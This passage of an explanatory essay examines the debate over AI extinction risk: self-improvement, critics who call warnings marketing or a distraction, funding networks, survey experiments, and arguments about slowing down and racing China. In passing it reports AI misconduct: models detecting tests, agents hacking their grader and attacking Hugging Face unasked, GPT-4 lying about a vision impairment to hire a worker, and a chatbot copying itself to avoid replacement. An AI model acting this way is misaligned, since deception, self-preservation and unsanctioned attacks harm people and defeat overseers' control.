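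AI now helps to build more capable AI, but this is recursive self-improvement only in a loose sense. Amadori and colleagues note that the term commonly refers to AI that can do most or all of the work of advancing AI research. At Google, people still guide or contribute to most code changes. El Louadi said that no one had seen sustained, open-ended and autonomous self-improvement, and that is still true. Kavukcuoglu said on a podcast in November that AI agents controlled only a portion of the computing power used to train the next Gemini, and that people still decided the direction. He told the *Financial Times* that Google would never completely give up human oversight, because it was wary of losing control of a rogue superintelligence.

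The evidence has moved further from El Louadi's view on strategic awareness. He thought models' tendency to flatter their users showed too much deference to people, the opposite of a cold pursuit of power. In 2026 Coxon said that models routinely know when people are testing them, and OpenAI's agents tried to hack the system that graded them. Sharp thinks safety organisations dramatised that incident, and recognising a test is far from having a plan to defeat humanity. But the ability to recognise a test is no longer hypothetical, and it is one of the abilities a machine would need to behave well only while people were watching.

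Nobody has observed lethal misalignment that resists every attempt to fix it. El Louadi wrote that standard techniques had cut the rate of catastrophic failures by orders of magnitude year after year, though he gave no figures. The incidents of 2026 show that these techniques still fail, but the companies responded with more monitoring, and it is too early to call the problem intractable.

The absence of lethal misalignment in 2025 is also weak evidence. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, an observation should change the odds between two hypotheses only if it is more likely under one than the other. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, nobody will see lethal misalignment until a system is strong enough to kill everyone. If they are wrong, nobody will ever see it, so its absence in 2025 was to be expected either way and leaves the odds about where they were. The lack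 of autonomous self-improvement is more informative, since people who expect an intelligence explosion would expect to see self-improvement develop as models improve.

### Mathematics and the threat to life

The Princeton mathematician Sergiu Klainerman argued in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) that AI's success in mathematics that year does not show a threat to human life. Some people took that success as proof that AI would soon surpass humans at everything. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with as many as 10,000 agents working together. In October the company released hundreds more results.

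His argument depends on the difference between proving theorems and inventing concepts. In the nineteenth century Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using roots can solve equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois then explained why, by studying the symmetries of an equation's solutions, and his theory transformed algebra. Klainerman believes AI does well at tasks like Abel's, where people have already stated the question and developed many of the methods, but that nobody has shown it can do what Galois did. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, disagrees. He predicted in July that within a few years AI would also surpass people at proposing conjectures and definitions.

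Klainerman applies the same distinction to self-improvement. AlphaEvolve and similar systems can improve parts of the machinery they learn with, including software that makes them better at making further changes, but people set the objectives and design the tests. He compares this with attempts to create life from simple chemicals. Biologists have made many of the components, such as a synthetic genome and DNA that copies itself inside artificial compartments, but have never got them to work together as a self-sustaining cell. He expects major advances in AI that require new ideas to keep coming from people, and he asks what measure of success could have guided a machine from Newton's mechanics to general relativity.

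Klainerman is right that skill at mathematics does not by itself imply danger. A machine that can only prove theorems threatens nobody, and Bostrom's argument requires a goal and the means to act on it as well as ability. But Klainerman has not shown that a dangerous machine would need to invent concepts. Breaking into computers, deceiving people and planning an attack all draw on existing knowledge and have clear measures of success, the conditions in which he thinks AI excels. His own example of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, shows that a machine can outplay all the engineers who built it even if, as he suspects, it is no more intelligent than they are.

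He also concedes more to the warning than his title suggests. He accepts that "errors and failures of control" matter even without malicious intent. He criticises companies for racing to build machines that surpass people in every intellectual capacity while warning that they may lose control of them. He treats the fear that superintelligence might escape human control as a separate concern, arising from the ambition to build it at all. He advises building powerful tools for science, medicine and industry instead. The Superintelligence Statement had called for something very similar a year earlier, though most of its signatories were far more frightened than he is.

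## The case that extinction warnings serve their authors and distract from present harms

Some critics care less about whether AI could kill everyone than about who gains when people say it could. They make three charges, often in the same article:

- Publicity: talk of extinction advertises AI and invites rules that favour the companies already in the lead.
- Network: a small, well-funded group of people made the idea respectable.
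- Distraction: attention to extinction displaces attention to the harm AI is already doing.

The claim that extinction warnings benefit the people who issue them and the claim that they distract from present harms need separate evidence. A company could profit from a true warning. A rich donor could fund research on extinction without drawing attention away from present harms, and unpaid volunteers could issue warnings frightening enough to push discrimination out of the news. El Louadi combines the two claims when he lists misallocated resources, regulatory capture and public paralysis as results of the same mistake.

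The best-known of these critics were studying the harms of AI before ChatGPT existed. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and others wrote a 2021 paper about "stochastic parrots", their name for systems that string words together by probability without understanding them. Google fired Gebru in 2020 for refusing to withdraw a paper on how AI harms marginalised people, according to Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*. Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, left Google in 2019 after organising employees against a contract to build vision software for military drones. She says Google forced her out, but Google says she chose to leave.

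### Extinction as advertising

Richard Seymour made the publicity charge most bluntly in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), arguing that people in the industry who say AI could kill everyone are really telling investors that nothing matters more than what they are building, and that it deserves more money than anything before it. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue in *The AI Con*, as Horgan summarises it in *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School*, that stories of doom imply that AI has extraordinary powers and that the public must therefore trust the people who build it to keep everyone safe.

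Critics often cite an example from OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4, in which the model hired a worker through the site Taskrabbit to solve a captcha, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked if it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. The historian Yuval Noah Harari retold this on television as proof that AI could already manipulate people. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) gives a fuller version, based on transcripts from the Alignment Research Center, which ran the test. OpenAI's report didn't mention that researchers had told the model to hire a person, had given it an account, a false name and a credit card, and had reminded it of the task when it lost track.

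The omission made GPT-4 look more independent than it was. Any explanation of why OpenAI left the details out is a guess, though, and the model did invent the excuse about its eyesight. People with no product to sell can exaggerate too. In July 2025, two years after leaving Google, Geoffrey Hinton told a London audience about a chatbot that had copied itself to another server to avoid being replaced. He did not mention that researchers had instructed the model to achieve its goal at all costs.

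Critics made the same complaint about the attack on Hugging Face in 2026. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, wrote that the researchers had panicked because their company's hacking software did what they had programmed it to do. Zitron (2026), in *AI Is Already In Dangerous Hands*, added that OpenAI had been testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 869 cybersecurity problems, most of which involve breaking into a particular system. The agents' hacking is less surprising if hacking was their assignment, but nobody had assigned them Hugging Face, and Dario Amodei was worried about their choice of target.

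The other half of the publicity charge is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. Compliance costs are one way this could happen. Suppose a licence to train large models costs $20 million a year. A company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1 per cent of it on the licence, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million would have to spend all of it. The larger company might therefore welcome the rule.

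In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru accused Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Amodei of marketing their systems as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" instead of discussing how unreliable they are. She said they also lobby to police themselves so that nobody can hold them liable under existing laws. Hanna and Bender had already given an example of self-policing in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. Executives met President Biden in summer 2023 and made voluntary commitments that the two writers called "toothless".

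These two accounts of capture predict different behaviour. A company that wants to burden its rivals should support strict, binding rules, and one that wants to police itself should resist them. A company's lobbying is therefore better evidence of its motives than its chief executive's statements about extinction. Amodei's September essay fits neither account neatly, since he offered voluntary inspection but also asked for government help in limiting companies like his own.

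Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues argue in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) that industries facing regulation usually play down their dangers, as tobacco and energy companies did. One weakness of this comparison is that a cigarette company gains nothing from telling customers its product is lethal, while an AI company that warns of superintelligence is also telling investors how powerful its product may become. Gebru's complaint assumes that companies benefit from such warnings, since she accuses them of talking about godlike machines to avoid discussing faulty ones.

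It is harder to show that the warnings attracted investment. Investment in generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and his co-authors, one of whom works at the Future of Life Institute, found no evidence that talk of extinction caused this. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT prompted both the investment and the worry. Even Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues only that a warning can double as a sales pitch, which a sincere warning can also do.

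Two of those who gave warnings, Daniel Kokotajlo and Jacob Coxon, were prepared to lose valuable shares when they left their companies. Bode dismissed Coxon as someone who had worked at Anthropic for "all of four months". Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, also finds the extinction scenario absurd, but he points out that Bode ignored Coxon's longer spell at OpenAI. Their willingness to lose shares is good evidence that the people who left were sincere, but it is little evidence about the companies' chief executives, who kept their jobs and shares.

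Whittaker thinks other people have made most of the sacrifices. She told Fast Company that Hinton did not support her, Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, another Google researcher, when they risked their careers to oppose what Google was doing. He then left at 75 to worldwide attention. She also noted that the people who raised concerns earliest were generally women, particularly women of colour, and that others found them easy to ignore. Google may well have found a warning about the distant future easier to tolerate than a campaign against a current military contract. But OpenAI did not welcome warnings from its staff either. Swoboda and colleagues note that in July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the American financial regulator that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks.

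The warning is also older than the companies. The mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote in 1960 that as machines became more efficient, the catastrophe of their dominance came "nearer and nearer", according to Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*. Alan Turing and I. J. Good had no AI product to sell, and Shane Legg and Altman voiced their fears before they had one. The subheading of Ball's October 2026 article, *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the threat "a story imposed by the AI industry itself", but Ball traces the warnings back to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book.

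Regardless of who had the idea first, Ball blames the industry for cultivating a myth of exceptionally clever men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and reporters for assuming that the people who make AI must know best. This would help explain why a junior researcher's posts, which said little that was new, caused such alarm in September 2026. Ball acknowledges that the posts may also have been the last straw for people already uneasy about how fast AI was changing their lives.

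One premise of the publicity charge now looks wrong. Hanna and Bender wrote that language models cannot reason and likened them to enormous Magic 8 Balls, the toys that give random answers to questions. A machine that solves the Navier–Stokes problem is doing more than giving random answers. Companies may still exaggerate what their systems can do, but critics can no longer assume that every claim of great power is invented.

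### The money behind the warning

Many of the people who funded and staffed early work on AI risk belonged to effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to try to work out how to do the most good. Many of them came to accept longtermism, which AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) defines as the idea that far-future effects should dominate present concerns in decisions. Longtermists reason that if the future could hold 10¹⁵ people, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a billion saves a million lives on average. Berkey, an early supporter of effective altruism, told the student magazine 34th Street (2026) that global poverty becomes "a rounding error" from this point of view.

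The largest funder was Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It made the grant that Bostrom's institute at Oxford could not fully spend. In 2017 it also promised OpenAI $30 million over three years, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. A book chapter on such donors, *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, identifies a tension between helping leading laboratories advance AI and trying to make it safe. The chapter also finds that these donors focus unusually heavily on technical problems and neglect social ones.

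When the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published the pause letter in 2023, reporters concentrated on Musk, whose foundation had given it about $4.2 million in 2021 and was its largest listed donor, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Mitchell, whose research the letter cited, told Reuters in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter promoted a narrative that "benefits the supporters of FLI". But in 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, had given the institute digital coins worth about $665 million, roughly 160 times as much as Musk's foundation gave that year. The institute could therefore campaign for years without needing money from Musk or any AI company.

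In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid the salaries of fellows working on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. These fellows can brief legislators who know little about AI and suggest whom to invite to hearings. Whittaker worried more about the companies' own influence on lawmakers. She told Context that meaningful regulation would have to come from "the people who are most at risk of harm".

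In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied how these people formed a single community with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. They examined its web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They describe an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows online debates about AI and the future, and takes a job building language models to reduce the danger. The student later realises that the same community is influencing companies, universities, journalists and politicians. Ahmed and colleagues say that a large amount of money from the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried in 2022 helped bring the community's ideas into the mainstream. His fund closed when his exchange went bankrupt that year, but the community remained strong.

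Mollie Gleiberman gives a much more hostile account in *Effective Altruism*, where she calls the movement a "Trojan horse" for transhumanism, the project of using technology to turn people into something more than human. In her view, its leaders and funders made transhumanism respectable by talking about safety instead of utopia. This fits some of the early history, since Bostrom hoped for a posthuman future and MIRI's founders first set out to speed up AI, but it fits Hinton and Stuart Russell poorly.

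None of this shows that the warning is false. Anyone can check Russell's arithmetic about the off switch without knowing who paid his salary. Gebru's research institute also relies on charitable foundations, but that is no reason to doubt that facial recognition has led to wrongful arrests. Funding matters more when people treat the number of worried experts as evidence. Suppose a donor hires 20 researchers because they already think AI threatens humanity. They will probably publish 20 worried papers whether or not the danger is real, so the number of papers is almost no evidence either way, and readers have to judge the arguments in them.

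The same caution applies to money from AI companies. Gebru and her co-authors have described academics in the field as "largely financially beholden to Silicon Valley". The journal *First Monday* published the paper by Ahmed and colleagues in a special issue on AI and power. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf argued in the issue's introduction that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists seem to limit what computer scientists can say in mainstream publications (quoted in Hendrix, 2024, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*).

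Money helps explain why the belief spread. Before 2014 few universities would have paid anyone to spend years thinking about superintelligence, and donors made it possible to do so for a living. Researchers also built their own forums and institutions outside academia. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that this freed them from academia's baggage but may also have deprived them of some of its strengths. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio did not need the donors' money or approval, and they changed their minds because of GPT-4. But by then a detailed argument already existed, and organisations were ready to publish a statement for them to sign.

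A study of a public event gives some idea of how well the argument for extinction risk persuades people who hear it. In March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes, using objections he had gathered from colleagues, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin and Soares asked attendees before and after the event how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both times.

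The median answer rose from the 40–60 per cent band to the 60–80 per cent band, which overstates the effect because the bands are wide and a few people crossing a boundary can move the median by 20 points. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer twice, 29 went up and 6 went down. Newcomers moved most. Of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

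These people had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title, and on average they already thought catastrophe about as likely as not. The poll had no comparison group. One of the two researchers was the speaker, and attendees may have felt some pressure to agree with him, even anonymously. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a stronger design, in which AI experts read one of four passages chosen at random, including an ordinary news article as a baseline. The Harvard result is consistent with talks and student groups winning over newcomers, but it does not show how long the change lasts or how the talk would affect people who would never have attended.

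### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

On 31 March 2023, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied to the pause letter in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with some of its proposals, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They were concerned about companies exploiting workers and taking data without permission, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also argued that talk of digital minds shifts the blame: "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders." If an AI system harms someone, people who think of it as an agent with its own plans may forget to ask who released it.

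Hanna and Bender added wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and software that cheats workers of their wages. Zitron complained that Coxon never mentioned the suicides and shootings that news reports had linked to ChatGPT. Bode thought the neglected story was that American regulators "no longer function". He accepted that automated hacking had become frighteningly fast, but thought reporters had ignored corruption and deregulation because doomsday was easier to cover.

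The charge has had support well beyond these critics. A 2023 *Nature* editorial was headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", though *Big bang, low bar* disputes it. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee called the apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, although it did not rule out catastrophe.

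Part of the disagreement is about the word "existential". Hinton told CNN that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. Whittaker replied that discrimination can be existential for the people it affects, who are often poor, disabled or Black. Most of these harms fall outside Bostrom's definition of existential risk, but that does not settle which problem a government should deal with first.

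The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines and opening lines about AI as an existential threat. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ.

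The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction charge is right, ratings of immediate harms should fall. The table shows how these ratings differed from the control group's. The adjusted P value is roughly the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, after allowing for the many comparisons made.

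| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
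| Impact of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harms | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven differences supports the charge. In May, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that just missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level. The larger June experiment did not reproduce this result. Its unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies that the true effect probably lay between about −0.2 and +0.4, so a fall as large as the one in May is unlikely, at least among Americans. People in June also rated immediate harms as much more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

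This is good evidence against a simple version of the distraction charge, in which a frightened reader stops worrying about bias or jobs. But the participants read five short items once, and by 2024 most people in the control group had probably seen similar stories elsewhere. Participants could also give every danger in the table a high rating, whereas editors, legislators and foundations have to divide limited space, time and money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Answering that would require counting news stories, hearings and grants over several years and estimating what would have happened without the warnings.

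What politicians did in 2023 and 2024 is some evidence against the claim that extinction had taken over the agenda. Swoboda and colleagues point out that President Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud and lost jobs as well as larger dangers. California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content, and vetoed one about catastrophic risk. But a few examples cannot show how much more politicians might have done about present harms if nobody had mentioned extinction. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are real. For example, someone worried about bias might want companies to focus on cleaning up training data, which might do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

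Warnings of extinction may also be a poor way to win the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that campaigns centred on existential risk had not produced lasting action, and that concern rose more when messages dealt with jobs, relationships and mental health. If so, campaigners who fear extinction have a practical reason to talk about present harms too. They also have reason to share Bode's complaint about weak regulators, because an agency that can't stop an insurer from using a faulty algorithm to refuse treatment is unlikely to be able to inspect a frontier AI laboratory.

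## The case that slowing down is the greater danger

On 6 June 2023, a week after the Statement on AI Risk, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published the essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He argued that AI could improve almost everything people do with their intelligence, and that the real danger was holding it back. His firm invests in AI start-ups, so he had money at stake. By 2026 the president of the United States held much the same view. Some opponents of a slowdown think AI poses no threat to human survival, while others think it may well pose one but expect a slowdown to make things worse.

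### The price of delay

Andreessen expected every child to have a patient AI tutor, every scientist to have an AI collaborator, and faster growth to raise wages. In a manifesto that October, he wrote that slowing AI down would cause deaths, and he called deaths that AI could have prevented had it not been held back "a form of murder".

Andreessen considered the fear of extinction a category error. He wrote that AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control, and that it doesn't want anything because it isn't alive. His position goes further than Yann LeCun's. Stuart Russell's example of a coffee robot, which needs only a reward, is a reply to both men. Andreessen's confidence that people would stay in control also looks weaker after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being asked to.

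The argument about lost benefits doesn't depend on his view of extinction, though. Amodei fears a catastrophe, but he also feels the harm of delay personally, because he survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. For a rough comparison of the two concerns, suppose advanced AI would prevent a third of the roughly 60 million deaths each year, so that a year's delay would mean 20 million more deaths. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so the delay would save as many lives as it lost, on average, if it cut the chance of extinction by a quarter of one percentage point (20 million ÷ 8 billion). Evan Hubinger puts the risk above 10 per cent, and even at 10 per cent the delay would need to remove only a fortieth of it. If the risk is one in a million, even eliminating it would not save enough lives, on average, to offset the 20 million deaths.

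Nick Bostrom, whose book did much to spread the warning about AI, compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition in a 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Everyone now alive will die without some such advance. Considering only their interests, he found that even a high risk of catastrophe could be worth taking, and that the best course was often to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. One can therefore accept Bostrom's warning and still object to a long delay. Including future generations would strengthen the case for caution, but the analysis also assumes that delay makes AI safer, which favors waiting.

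### Rules that protect the leaders

Andreessen argued against regulation with an old account of American Prohibition, in which Baptists sincerely wanted to ban alcohol and bootleggers supported the ban because they would profit from it. He thought most people who feared AI were sincere, like the Baptists, while company heads who asked for regulation were acting like the bootleggers. He believed the bootleggers usually win, and that regulation would create a government-protected cartel of AI companies. He wanted large companies, start-ups and open-source developers to be free to build AI as fast as they could.

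JD Vance, the American vice-president, brought this argument to an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025. He said he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety, and that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". He warned that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. When a large, established company asks for safety rules, he said, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. He said he was not dismissing all safety concerns, but he did not discuss extinction.

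David Sacks, an investor who was the White House's AI adviser until March 2026 and still helps lead the president's council on science and technology, has made this charge against Anthropic. In July 2026 he objected to labelling Chinese open models as stolen property, saying it would "put a dagger through the heart" of American open-source development. American companies can download such models, run them on their own machines and train them further. He said Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition", according to *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026).

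Amodei called for slower progress on 12 September, and within a day Sacks replied that Anthropic and OpenAI were free to slow down. He wrote that the simplest way to avoid building superintelligence was to "agree not to build it" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He told them to stop asking for two things in return. One was an exemption from antitrust law, which he said they wanted "so you can form a cartel". The other was a government approval process that would override product liability, the law that lets people sue over harm from a defective product. He thought liability and market pressure already disciplined the companies. He also denied that METR, the testing organisation Amodei had suggested as an outside evaluator, was independent of Anthropic's investors and staff.

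The Patriot Post column *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) argues that slowing down is the greater danger. Its author says Anthropic's model Claude wrote most of it. The column cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and in 40 years never approved a new major carrier. It also points out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the government to mediate talks between competitors "for antitrust reasons".

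That last point shows a difficulty in Sacks's advice. Each company can slow down by itself but fears that the others won't, and an agreement among competitors to slow development is the kind that antitrust law restricts. Sacks told the companies to agree but refused them the exemption that might make an agreement legally safe. Liability also suits faulty products better than the danger Amodei described, because a company can lose no more than it owns and nobody can sue after an extinction.

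The worry about incumbents is stronger, but it depends on how legislators write the rule. A threshold based on model size would exempt most start-ups until they tried to build frontier models, which is when they would become serious competitors. An effective worldwide halt would also require inspectors to know where most of the advanced chips are, which would give whoever runs the inspections considerable power.

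### Trump's statements, 10 to 21 September 2026

On Thursday 10 September, two days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a reporter asked President Trump whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he answered, according to Business Standard's *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (2026). He worried instead that the United States would be in "a very bad position" if it lost the race. He put the American lead over China at about a year.

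On Sunday 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay, reporters in Ireland asked Trump whether the industry should slow down or face more regulation. "We could put guardrails," he said, but "very negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen". He wanted the United States to stay ahead because "whoever wins AI wins" (Erickson and Halpin, 2026, *Trump says 'very negative forces' raising exaggerated concerns over AI*).

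By Monday 14 September, Trump had turned against guardrails. In posts quoted in Geo News' *Trump rejects AI guardrails, calls fears of humanity's imminent extinction 'hoax'* (2026), he alleged a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and wrote that "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" was "a HOAX". He said the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He asked why companies wanted regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy", and said Amodei was "now pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'". Basu's *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026) reports that he also telephoned a technology conference in Los Angeles that day and told the audience that "the robots will not be taking over".

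A week later, on 21 September, he wrote that the fear of AI was "more of a Hoax" than the Russia investigation, the Ukraine affair or climate change. In the post, quoted in Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings* (2026), he also promised that "We will be careful". He said the Justice Department and other law enforcement bodies would "rein things in if we have to", but that he would "only encourage AI or, SI (SUPER INTELLIGENCE)!"

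Trump based his argument on who was issuing the warnings, who he said had also predicted that global warming would kill everyone within twelve years. He gave no reason why a superintelligent machine would be safe. Sacks and his podcast co-hosts had suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop", or psychological operation, tied to the election season and to competition from open-source AI. Even if some campaigners did coordinate, that would not be evidence of what the machines will do. Trump's promise to rein things in depends on officials noticing a problem in time and on somebody still being able to switch the system off, and both are in dispute.

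Sacks objected to new rules but was content for the companies to slow down voluntarily. Trump thought any slowdown would waste the lead over China, and by that reasoning a voluntary one does as much damage as a compulsory one.

### The race argument

The idea of a race with China was well established in Washington by then. Andreessen had written in 2023 that the single greatest risk of AI was that China would achieve global dominance, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, took a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer notes that this story serves the companies that tell it. It may still be true, and it rests on three premises:

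1. The rival will not slow down if we do.
2. The rival would do serious harm with a lead.
3. Racing adds too little risk of catastrophe to outweigh the harm of losing.

Leaving aside the benefits of getting AI sooner, racing is a better choice for a country than slowing down if it reduces the expected harm from a rival taking the lead by more than it increases the expected harm from a catastrophe. The expected harm of each outcome is its probability multiplied by the harm it would do.

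For example, slowing down might raise the rival's chance of taking the lead from 20 to 60 per cent and cut the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 7 per cent. The country should then race only if a catastrophe would be less than about 13 times as bad as losing the lead (0.4 ÷ 0.03). If the rival would slow down too, its chance of taking the lead stays at 20 per cent, and any reduction in the risk of catastrophe is worth having. But if the rival would carry on and cause the same catastrophe anyway, slowing down alone barely changes the risk, and racing can be the better choice even when the danger is very large. The relevant risk is the amount that racing adds, so someone can think AI very dangerous and still want to race.

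**The rival.** Coxon disputes the first premise, or at least the assumption that nobody can change it. He told NBC that without international coordination the United States risked "running the same race with China", which could be equally dangerous. Geoffrey Hinton, who doubted in 2023 that China would copy an American pause, still hoped that the two countries would cooperate. Trump wrote on 14 September that President Xi Jinping had just announced that China would do "absolutely nothing to stand in the way of AI". But the day before, China's minister of state security had warned that AI endangered the country's security. He was mainly worried about foreign powers using AI, which could be as much a reason to race as to negotiate.

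According to the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the second premise usually rests on the idea that whoever first builds something like AGI will use it to gain a strategic advantage and so win. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks what the leading country would be ahead in. One country might have the best model while the other has more robots in its factories, and turning a model into military power takes minerals, energy, engineers and supply chains. He accepts that the United States needs AI for its defence and can't just stop while China continues, but he objects to treating a small advantage in models as domination when a rival's next release might erase it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's view that inventions change the world slowly also implies that a few months' lead matters less than proponents of the race argument suppose.

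Bauschard adds that a decisive lead could provoke a war. If Chinese leaders believed American companies were close to AGI, they might attack Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before those companies succeeded. In that case, racing carries a risk that the simple calculation above leaves out.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares deny the third premise. They expect superintelligence to kill everyone, whoever builds it, so neither country can win the race. Trump and Andreessen put the risk of catastrophe at or near zero, which leaves little or no risk to weigh against pressing on. If Trump and Andreessen are right, the medical and economic benefits are reason enough for a country to press on, even without a rival.

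### Amodei on China

Amodei accepts the first two premises, but in his essay of 12 September, as quoted by Bauschard, he writes that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". He expects that Chinese projects would run the alignment risks that he says American companies are carefully preventing. If they avoided those risks, he thinks China would be able to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He therefore thinks companies in democratic countries can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party.

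In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei argued that a country with a lead can spend some of it on safety, while a country in an even race cannot. He preferred widening the gap with export controls to building faster. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that in his September essay he asked Washington to block sales to China of powerful chips and the machines that make them, and to stop smuggling and remote access to data centres elsewhere. Anthropic calls computing power the most important ingredient for frontier models and says democracies have a substantial lead in it. Feith (2026) told a Senate committee in June that this was likely to be the decisive factor, and that China's best chips were falling further behind.

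The rule leaves little time. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two of alignment work, but if Trump is right that the lead is about a year, American companies could gain only about one year, and they would have no lead left at the end of it. Export controls might extend the lead, but they might also make his third step, coordination with authoritarian governments, harder. China's Foreign Ministry called his warning about Chinese AI "fearmongering", according to the Associated Press' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Still, the United States restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War and negotiated nuclear arms limits with it.

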